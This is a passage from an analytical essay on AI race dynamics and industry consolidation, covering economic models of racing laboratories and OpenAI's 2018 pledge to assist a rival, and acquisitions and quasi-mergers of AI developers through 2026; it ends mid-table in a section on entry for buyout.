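Models published in 2026 give developers more realistic choices. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause catastrophe when it arrives. In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Reducing the number of firms therefore makes the world better off in some circumstances.

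That conclusion depends on keeping the industry's total resources fixed. A buyout that also attracts new money is different, because in the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The number of firms may also rise again if founders who have sold one company start another.

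*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too little as well as too early, compared with what would maximise their joint profits. A firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. Merging two firms that were each waiting for the other could therefore bring a risky product to market sooner. The paper also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike, which could be a drawback of working closely together.

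*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much danger competition adds. It models three laboratories progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and reaching the final stage early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

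| | Time to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with the prize awarded regardless of speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule limits all three | 69 months | 6% |

The laboratories race partly because each bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and partly because each wants the prize. Gan measures the two motives by how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept another month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%, which just covers the cost of waiting for profits. A racing laboratory demands 8.3%. It would demand 0.75% if it ignored only the danger to the others, and competition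 for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5%.

The estimated effect of competition for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes that competition first, he closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it causes, removing the competition closes only another 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The prize's large contribution is also partly a result of the speed Gan assumed, because he set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research.

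Even so, the model suggests that sharing the winnings could help a lot. When Gan cut the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, the risk fell from 75% to 49%, slightly better than merging three laboratories into two. Merging five into four did not help, because laboratories in both cases were already racing at the maximum speed the model allows. Gan assumes that adding laboratories doesn't increase the total danger at a given speed. When he dropped this assumption, extra laboratories sometimes made each one slow down, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

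Restraint by one laboratory lowers the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one laboratory slows to the pace that rule would set, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Gan therefore expects voluntary promises about speed to break down, and expects the White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to leave the race unchanged.

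Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it added. Karnofsky, by contrast, wanted a careful leader to withhold much of this information. They differ mainly because Gan includes only laboratories that the shared catastrophe would ruin and that respond sensibly to that risk. Gan acknowledges that publication would also help foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out, and that delayed publication or private research would restart the competition.

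Gan counts the danger from every laboratory, including one that arrives late, but only until that laboratory reaches the end point. He assumes the danger then ends, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. He also leaves out prices and consumers, which limits what can be concluded from the model about competition policy. The model gives some support for treating agreements on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but Gan says it does not prove that exempting laboratories from antitrust law would be harmless.

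### Slowing down without a merger

Two firms may be able to slow down together while remaining independent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only if at least one firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

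The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves to match safety research. What they do depends on the *effective hazard*, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can settle into racing, and permanent pacing from that point is impossible.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, they can settle into either racing or pacing.
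- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Both firms would do better by pacing together, but a leader whose rival always races does slightly worse by slowing down. For each unit of its initial profit rate, the leader expects 0.3396 if it waits for the rival to catch up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races throughout.

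The lower threshold is also where pacing together becomes more profitable for the two firms than racing together. Below it, a single owner who cared only about profit and had to choose between having both firms race and having both pace would therefore also have them race. A merger is most useful between the thresholds, where independent firms may keep racing even though neither wants to. They can also stop racing without merging if each believes that the other will pace as long as it does and race if it doesn't.

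Weaker rivalry always makes the firms safer in Armstrong's model, but not in this one. If the hazard is the same however far the firms go beyond safety research, weaker rivalry (a smaller β) raises the lower threshold, because the firms lose less from each other's progress and gain more by advancing together. Faster safety research (a higher *g*) helps by lowering both thresholds.

Pacing is harder if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build up a lead. If the hazard is high, pacing survives any delay. If it is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and if it is very low, pacing fails however short the delay is. This suggests a partnership could be useful just by letting each firm see the other's unreleased systems.

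Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ at 1 face a 67% risk if they know each other's capabilities and a 50% risk if they don't even know their own. Their teams choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can only respond by cutting corners on safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can catch a cheater and respond. More openness therefore probably helps between firms that have agreed to slow down, but may do harm between firms that have not.

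Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so no third firm can take advantage if the two show restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A model of the international race from the research organisation RAND is less encouraging and suggests that countries will still have reasons to accelerate.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found a middle range of risk in which unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off developing safely. Their simulated developers copy whichever strategies have been most successful, and unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the main prize is close, the range runs from a 33% to about a 78% risk of a setback. Below 33%, the model favours taking risks because the benefits of speed outweigh the modest setback.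 That conclusion would be hard to justify if the setback were human extinction.

Experimental evidence about how competitors behave is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to copy their opponent's last choice between safe and unsafe development. One careless developer could therefore make others careless too, although a laboratory experiment is weak evidence about how large companies would act.

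### When better safety methods make developers faster

Developers might respond to better safety methods by taking more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This is called *risk compensation*. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Paolo Bova and colleagues have studied it with models in which developers trade safety against performance. A safety method that needs fewer resources lets a developer have more of both. But if winning matters enough, the developer may put so much of the savings into performance that the overall risk rises. Allan Dafoe, who has worked on these models, warned that they can often give counter-intuitive results.

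In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at all three laboratories would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if they kept to their original speed. But they increase capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the laboratories lose between 26% and 34% of the benefit by speeding up. Doubling the productivity of safety research still reduces the risk to 44%, so sharing methods is clearly worthwhile. The outcome depends on how much faster the laboratories can go, and Gan's already devote half of their computing power to capability research.

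Armstrong's model can show how sharing a method affects the leader's safety, although Armstrong and colleagues do not use it this way. Suppose the lead is 0.3, the runner-up's enmity is 0.8, and a new method halves how much each unit of safety slows a developer down. Without the method, the leader's safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If only the leader has the method, it can be completely safe and stay in front. If it shares the method, its safety falls from 1 to 0.75, because the runner-up can now overtake with less risk and is more tempted to try, so the leader has to hurry.

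Sharing the safety method therefore looks like a mistake if only the first AI matters. But the runner-up may still build its AI a year later, and that AI would be safer with the method than without it. The leader would have to weigh this benefit, which Armstrong's model leaves out, against the extra risk in its own system.

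## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

In Armstrong's race model, a leader can be completely safe and still win if its closest rival does not mind losing. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to become such a rival if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first. It would then "stop competing with and start assisting this project", because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

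OpenAI asked for nothing in exchange, neither money nor a share in the rival's success. An ordinary company that helped a rival on these terms would be giving away its shareholders' money, but the terms suited a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said in the charter that it would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else achieve it.

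### What would trigger the pledge

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Outsiders can partly check whether a company is safety-conscious, for example by looking at how it tests its models and whether it ever delays a release. It is harder to say whose values a project should be aligned with. The charter opposes uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, so a rival that planned to keep AGI for itself would presumably not qualify. But whoever builds AGI first will gain a lot of power, whatever they intend. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, the OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist thinks that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be someone skilled at wielding power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. Anyone who believes this will rarely find a rival that clearly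 deserves help.

The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. It has a strong reason to find fault, since approving a rival would oblige it to stop competing and help that rival. Directors who disagree may also face consequences for saying so. In October 2023, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave. Directors could still compare the companies in private, but the pledge requires OpenAI to act publicly on a judgement much like Toner's.

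OpenAI defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and still used this definition in a letter to California's attorney general seven years later (OpenAI, 2025). People could still disagree about which work counts and how reliably a system must do it. OpenAI also can't easily tell how close a rival is to AGI, because the most advanced systems are often unreleased. The rival would probably have to show OpenAI its secrets before it could claim OpenAI's help.

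The example trigger is more precise, but "success" could mean several things. Suppose four equally capable laboratories, including OpenAI, are racing, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If success means building it first, each has a 20% chance, so no rival triggers the pledge, even though a close race is what OpenAI was worried about. If success means building AGI within two years regardless of who else does, each laboratory could have a 60% chance. All three rivals would then qualify, although OpenAI would be as close to AGI as any of them. If success means building AGI safely, a rival with a 60% chance of building it, and a 70% chance of making it safe if it does, has a 42% chance of success and does not qualify.

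Under most of these interpretations, a rival that slows down to do more safety work becomes less likely to receive help, because its chance of finishing within two years falls. OpenAI would meanwhile keep competing. It wrote in the same charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough. The pledge therefore permits a race until a developer is close to finishing. Taking effect two years before the finish may still be early enough to matter, since the race between three laboratories in Gan's model lasts only 18 months.

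### What OpenAI would have to do

OpenAI's pledge to stop competing could mean anything from pausing the training of new models to closing the company, and its pledge to assist a rival could mean lending safety researchers, handing over computing power, or merging. If the rival used OpenAI's computers to make its AI more capable, AGI would arrive sooner and might be no safer. The pledge would work as intended if the rival spent longer on testing because it faced less competition. But other developers could still be close behind and limit how far the rival slowed down, and OpenAI's staff, customers and investors might leave for one of them.

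### Microsoft's investment in 2019

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, held a senior position at OpenAI when it wrote the charter. Tech Brew, summarising *New Yorker* reporting, describes notes in which Amodei argued for a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would give its resources to a rival that came closer to building AGI safely. The clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

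This is Amodei's account, and he now leads a company that the pledge might have benefited. If he is right, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block a merger, the fullest form of assistance, little more than a year after making the pledge. The veto would not have prevented OpenAI from pausing its own work or lending staff. But Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and had little reason to let it merge with a competitor.

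The deal also damaged trust between the people who would later have to negotiate. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei's complaints against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included the lack of transparency about the deal. Amodei and his sister Daniela left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

People sometimes confuse the pledge with a separate agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement's wording from 2019 until it apparently ended on 27 April 2026. Both companies had money at stake, so each had a reason to hold the other to the terms, whereas no particular rival had a comparable claim under the charter.

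### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, after its board fired Altman over concerns about trust. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

Within days, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. He was one of at least four executives the board approached about the job, and the merger idea "didn't get very far".

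Sutskever testified two years later that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. As he remembered it, the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a call that weekend, and they then held another call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. Anthropic was excited but raised practical difficulties.

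Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. When the lawyer asked why, he said only that he did not want the merger. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputed his account on social media. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a proposal, according to the news site of 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station. He also said that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion.

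It is therefore fairly well established that the talks happened, but who began them and how much the directors wanted a merger remain in dispute. Sutskever took part in the call with Anthropic, so his account of it is first-hand. He knows about the original contact only through Toner, and the two now disagree.

It is also unclear why the talks failed. Sutskever said that Anthropic had raised "practical obstacles", that he did not know what they were, and that the discussions had lasted "extremely briefly". Marketing AI Institute suggested that the two companies' agreements with investors were the likely problem. Microsoft's reported veto would fit this explanation, but Sutskever did not connect it to the failure in his testimony.

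The directors were also quickly losing control of OpenAI. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by Monday 20 November Sutskever deeply regretted his part in it and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Later that week the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman. If the board had tried to hand the company to Anthropic, it would have needed the same employees to cooperate.

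Nothing in Sutskever's account suggests that anyone invoked the charter or thought Anthropic was close to AGI. But he described one exchange about the idea behind the pledge. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. To keep the pledge, OpenAI's leaders would have to agree that such circumstances had arrived, even though their jobs and most of their wealth depended on denying it.

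The people making that judgement may also have ties to the rival. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, and about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. Such ties make it easy for opponents of a merger to call Toner's judgement biased, though they do not show that it was wrong. They are common in a field where many of the people who worry about AGI know each other.

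### The pledge after OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and ending the nonprofit's control over it. The proposal did not mention the pledge. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, obtained several changes before agreeing not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the new company "will publish" the charter, which describes its principles for carrying out its mission.

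Campaigners against the restructuring welcomed this. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, treats it as a renewed commitment to stop competing and assist a rival. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions". But the signatories add that the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. They also ask OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the pledge.

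The memorandum requires the nonprofit to give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. It does not require notice of changes to the 2018 charter, which contains the pledge. OpenAI could therefore abandon the pledge without notifying the attorney general, but would have to give notice if it fulfilled the pledge through a merger that changed control.

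The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would be better. Helping a rival win would presumably cost the nonprofit much of this money.

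However, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. A decision to stop competing could count as a safety issue, since the charter lists the pledge under "Long-term safety". The memorandum does not settle this, and a director who wanted to keep competing could call the choice a business decision.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

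By March 2026, some people thought the time had come for OpenAI to keep its promise. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, published on daily.dev, summarises their argument. Altman's predictions now put AGI about two years away, and OpenAI's main models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google on AI leaderboards, so OpenAI seemed to meet its own condition for giving up.

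Altman's public statements make it hard for OpenAI to claim that AGI is still remote. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that it would probably arrive during the current president's term, which ends in January 2029. But that forecast is about when AGI will be built, not who will build it. Altman might well expect OpenAI to be first, in which case no rival would be about to build it "before we do". Leaderboards compare models that companies have already released, and the rankings can change with the next release.

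Two companies were also ahead, and the argument gives no reason for OpenAI to help one over the other. Google would be an awkward choice, since a message from before OpenAI's founding, quoted in the same letter, suggested it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop AI first. Anthropic seems a more natural candidate because its founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, but OpenAI would have to accept the judgement of people who left partly because they distrusted its leaders.

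The argument therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But it puts some of the burden of explanation on OpenAI, because a company that says AGI is near should be able to say whether any rival qualifies for its help and, if not, why.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The pledge is not among them. In the nearest passage, Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further".

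In the new passage, OpenAI predicts that it will cooperate but does not promise to yield to a rival. The old pledge offered assistance only to a careful project that was ahead of OpenAI, whereas the new passage could cover a reckless developer, one that is behind, or a government. Such a pause could therefore reduce the danger from more developers than the old pledge could, if they agreed to it.

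*Their principles*, a critical commentary, describes the pledge as "Not amended. Not re-scoped. Gone." It notes that OpenAI mentioned AGI 12 times in the charter and only twice in the new document, and argues that OpenAI has replaced commitments with statements of belief. That argument is partly unfair, since Altman still writes that OpenAI "will resist" concentrated power and "will work with other companies" on new risks. But he doesn't mention the pledge or explain why he left it out, even though he promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

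The document itself contains a possible explanation. Altman writes that power over superintelligence could lie with a handful of companies or with people in general, and that the second would be much better. If he is right, uniting the leading laboratories behind one project could be a mistake even if it made the technology safer. However, Altman does not apply this reasoning to the pledge, and OpenAI would have needed to weigh it against the danger of a race, which it had described in 2018.

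The charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so the company could still say it was publishing the charter as California required. In June, however, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and listed the new ones. It has not made clear whether these principles replace the pledge or whether both apply.

### Too vague, or never tested?

A defender of the pledge could argue that it has never been properly tested. The 2023 talks arose from a dispute over OpenAI's leadership, and there seems to be no public case of a rival showing that it was about to build AGI and asking for help. Some vagueness was also sensible in 2018, when nobody could know what an almost finished AGI would look like. A numerical threshold on the tests of that time would soon have become useless.

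But OpenAI could have made the pledge more precise as it learned more. It could have named an outside panel to judge its rivals, or published each year which projects it considered close and careful. When it restructured, it could have written the pledge into the new company's certificate. Instead, it reportedly let Microsoft veto a merger, left the pledge out of the certificate, and then left it out of its principles when at least some outsiders thought it was due to be honored. It is therefore hard to blame the whole problem on a lack of occasions to apply the pledge. Without an agreed judge or threshold, OpenAI could also let a real occasion pass and nobody could show that it had.

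Even a binding pledge would have reduced the danger from only one developer. In the earlier example of ten developers, seven cautious and three reckless, removing one cautious developer lowers the total risk by about one percentage point. Most of the benefit would have to come from what the leader did with OpenAI's help, such as slowing down or defending everyone against reckless developers, and OpenAI left that to case-by-case agreements.

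## Buying rival AI companies

OpenAI promised to help a rival without payment, but most companies expect to be paid. Large technology firms have been buying AI developers for more than a decade, mainly to get their engineers and products rather than to make the AI race safer. Their deals are still evidence of whether a purchase removes an independent developer, and whether its staff stop building AI or continue under the new owner.

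### DeepMind's conditions

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build AGI, on 26 January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had made it a condition that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that it set up an ethics board.

Almost nothing about the board became public. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about it and received one on-the-record answer. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the company had convened the board but that its discussions were confidential.

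In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for "all lawful use", including in classified settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google also reportedly agreed to adjust the model's safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, complained that Google could not veto any use, and later resigned. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls the episode a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that something like this would not happen.

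Both of Patell and Guest's worries about promises apply to this sale: military contracts became far more attractive after 2014, and the people changed, with Hassabis giving up his main management role in August 2026. A seller can ask for any terms before a sale, but it usually can't take the company back if the buyer later breaks them.

Google's purchase of DeepMind removed an independent developer, but DeepMind's research continued with more money and computing power. Google already had another AI team, Google Brain, and ran the two separately until 2023, when it merged them, saying it wanted to make faster progress.

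The sale also helped to create a competitor. *Book review*, about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes Hassabis's hope that one team would develop advanced AI. Instead, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others, who did not want Google to control the technology, launched OpenAI as a rival in December 2015, after a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

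### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In 2024, three large companies each took over much of a smaller AI developer without buying it. Each hired the developer's founders and other staff and paid to license its technology.

- In March, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection, along with most of Inflection's staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million.
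- In June, Amazon hired David Luan and other founders of Adept, which was building AI to operate ordinary software.
- In August, Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, Kazimirov (2025) calls these deals *quasi-mergers*. A buyer that purchases a company outright for its engineers can close whatever remains. In a quasi-merger, the smaller company survives and usually keeps its technology, so it could become a threat again. The licence helps to prevent that, and if it is exclusive, the company can't offer its technology to anyone else. Even without exclusivity, the company has lost its developers and investors and may achieve little.

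All three companies largely gave up competing to build the most advanced models. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, Adept stopped pursuing general intelligence, and Character.AI began to rely more on other companies' models. In that sense, the deals removed three independent developers, though all three had been struggling with the cost of training large models and might have dropped out anyway. Kazimirov accepts that a quasi-merger may save a company that would otherwise have failed.

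The engineers kept developing AI, now for richer employers. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and his division began training its own large models. Microsoft had depended mostly on OpenAI until then, so the Inflection deal may have replaced a weak developer with a stronger one. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

### Owners who refuse

On 14 February 2025, OpenAI's board unanimously rejected a $97.4 billion cash offer for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The offer came from investors led by Musk, who had his own AI company, xAI. Musk said he would make OpenAI an "open-source, safety-focused force for good" again, as Ghaffary and Metz (2025) reported in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*. The purchase would have put two leading developers under one owner, but publishing OpenAI's models, as "open-source" implies, would have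 let many more people build on them.

The board said OpenAI was not for sale. Its lawyer added that the directors' only duty was to OpenAI's mission, and that a competitor could not decide what was best for it. A board with such a duty can turn down a price that ordinary directors would have to consider seriously.

The directors may have had reasons besides principle to refuse. They may have thought the offer was too low, since OpenAI was negotiating an investment that would value it at up to $300 billion. After the restructuring later that year, the nonprofit's stake was worth well over Musk's price. The directors may also have doubted that Musk meant it, since his lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped converting to a for-profit. Altman called the bid an attempt to "slow us down". Although it failed, the bid put a public price on the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder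 for OpenAI to pay the nonprofit less.

In 2025, Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which investors then valued at $32 billion. Ilya Sutskever had co-founded the company in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Sutskever refused the offer, and Meta then hired Daniel Gross, his co-founder and the company's chief executive. Sutskever took over as chief executive and said in an interview that November that Gross was the only person who had left for Meta.

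Meta therefore gained one executive but did not eliminate a rival developer. It is doubtful whether the world would have been safer if Sutskever had accepted, because Safe Superintelligence had no products to rush out, while Meta wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Owners who take the dangers of AI seriously have good reason to refuse a buyer they consider less careful, so buyouts won't necessarily put AI companies under the most careful management.

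### Governments that block a sale

A buyout may fail even when the owners are willing to sell, because a government can intervene. In late December 2025, Meta completed its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion. Manus is a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for users. On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would investigate the deal. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that on 27 April the country's main planning agency ordered the companies to reverse it.

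The agency gave no detailed reasons. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) connects the order to Chinese concern about the transfer of advanced technology. In March, China had already barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta had several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, and it began preparing to comply. A buyer's engineers keep what they have learned even if it returns shares and offices, and Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, notes that it was unclear how anyone could restore the assets four months after the sale.

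Manus was a relatively easy case because it had moved its headquarters out of China and built its agents largely on other companies' models, so buying it would not have removed a developer of powerful AI. If China would not allow the sale of such a company, an American laboratory has little hope of buying one of China's leading developers. The United States would presumably be just as unwilling to let a Chinese company buy OpenAI or Anthropic. Buyouts can therefore reduce competition within a country or among its allies, but they can do almost nothing to reduce it between the United States and China.

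### The larger deals of 2026

Most of the biggest recent deals were not between two developers of advanced models. In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026). In December 2025, Nvidia had also made a quasi-merger with Groq, a chip designer, by licensing its technology and hiring its founder. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion, which neither company confirmed.

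In November 2026, Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla were negotiating a merger that would combine his work on AI, robots, cars and rockets, according to CNA's *SpaceX, Tesla merger talks progress, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The deal could be enormous, but it would not remove an independent decision-maker because Musk already ran both companies.

Nvidia came closest to buying a rival developer with Reflection AI, which trains models with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Nvidia had already invested $800 million in Reflection. In October 2026 it was in early talks to invest more, buy the company outright, or hire its staff and license its technology, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026). Reflection had released its first open-weight model, Beam, days before. Even if the company is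 sold, nobody can recall the copies of Beam that others have already downloaded.

Nvidia also has little reason to slow Reflection down. *NVIDIA-Aktie* points out that demand for Nvidia's chips rises when companies and governments run open models on their own computers. Nvidia earns more when more organisations train and run AI, so it may readily buy AI developers without making any of them less dangerous.

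### Staff who leave and start again

Reflection also shows that after a developer is bought, its researchers can leave and found another. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014. Ten years later, two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection. By April 2026, before Reflection had released an open-weight model, Laskin was seeking new investment at a valuation of $25 billion. If Nvidia buys Reflection, a second large firm will have paid for expertise that DeepMind helped develop, at many times the price Google paid for DeepMind.

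Suleyman went through the same cycle faster. He and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. He left Google in 2022 to co-found Inflection and joined Microsoft two years later.

A much larger group left Google in 2026. On 5 August, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, announced Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. By 2 December it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). The company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment and learning from the result, starting with machine learning research. It says it has run more than 5,000 automatic cycles in which AI agents improve its models and infrastructure. Companies of this kind are especially important to watch for anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development.

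Alphabet, Google's parent, was among the investors. Its stake gives it a share of any success and perhaps some influence, but Dean and his colleagues now decide what to build. Google had kept many of them for decades, but they eventually left.

The price of Hugging Face includes up to $1 billion to persuade employees to stay, but such payments usually last only a few years. California, where many AI companies are based, also limits what a buyer can do by contract. Its courts generally won't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join or start a competitor. They make an exception for people who sell their own business, so a buyer may be able to restrict the founders for a while, but not most of the engineers.

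### Entry for buyout

Buying rivals can also encourage people to start more of them. The economist Eric Rasmusen called this *entry for buyout* in 1988. A company that would be unprofitable on its own may still be worth starting if an established firm will buy it to remove a competitor.

Suppose a new laboratory costs $1 billion to start. It has a 10% chance of being worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so investors can expect only $0.5 billion back and won't fund it. Now suppose the leading company begins buying such laboratories for $2 billion each. If investors think there is a probability *p* that it will buy theirs, they expect

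2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) billion dollars.

This exceeds the $1 billion cost once *p* is above one-third. Buying only some laboratories can therefore attract new ones, if the leader buys often enough for investors to take the chance.

Each purchase can still look sensible to the leader. If an independent rival would cost it $3 billion in lost profits and added danger, paying $2 billion saves $1 billion. But suppose each purchase leads, on average, to *r* new laboratories, which the leader must also buy. Those purchases lead to more laboratories, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the leader must make 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) purchases to reduce the number of rivals by one.

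| New laboratories per purchase | Purchases needed to remove one rival | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
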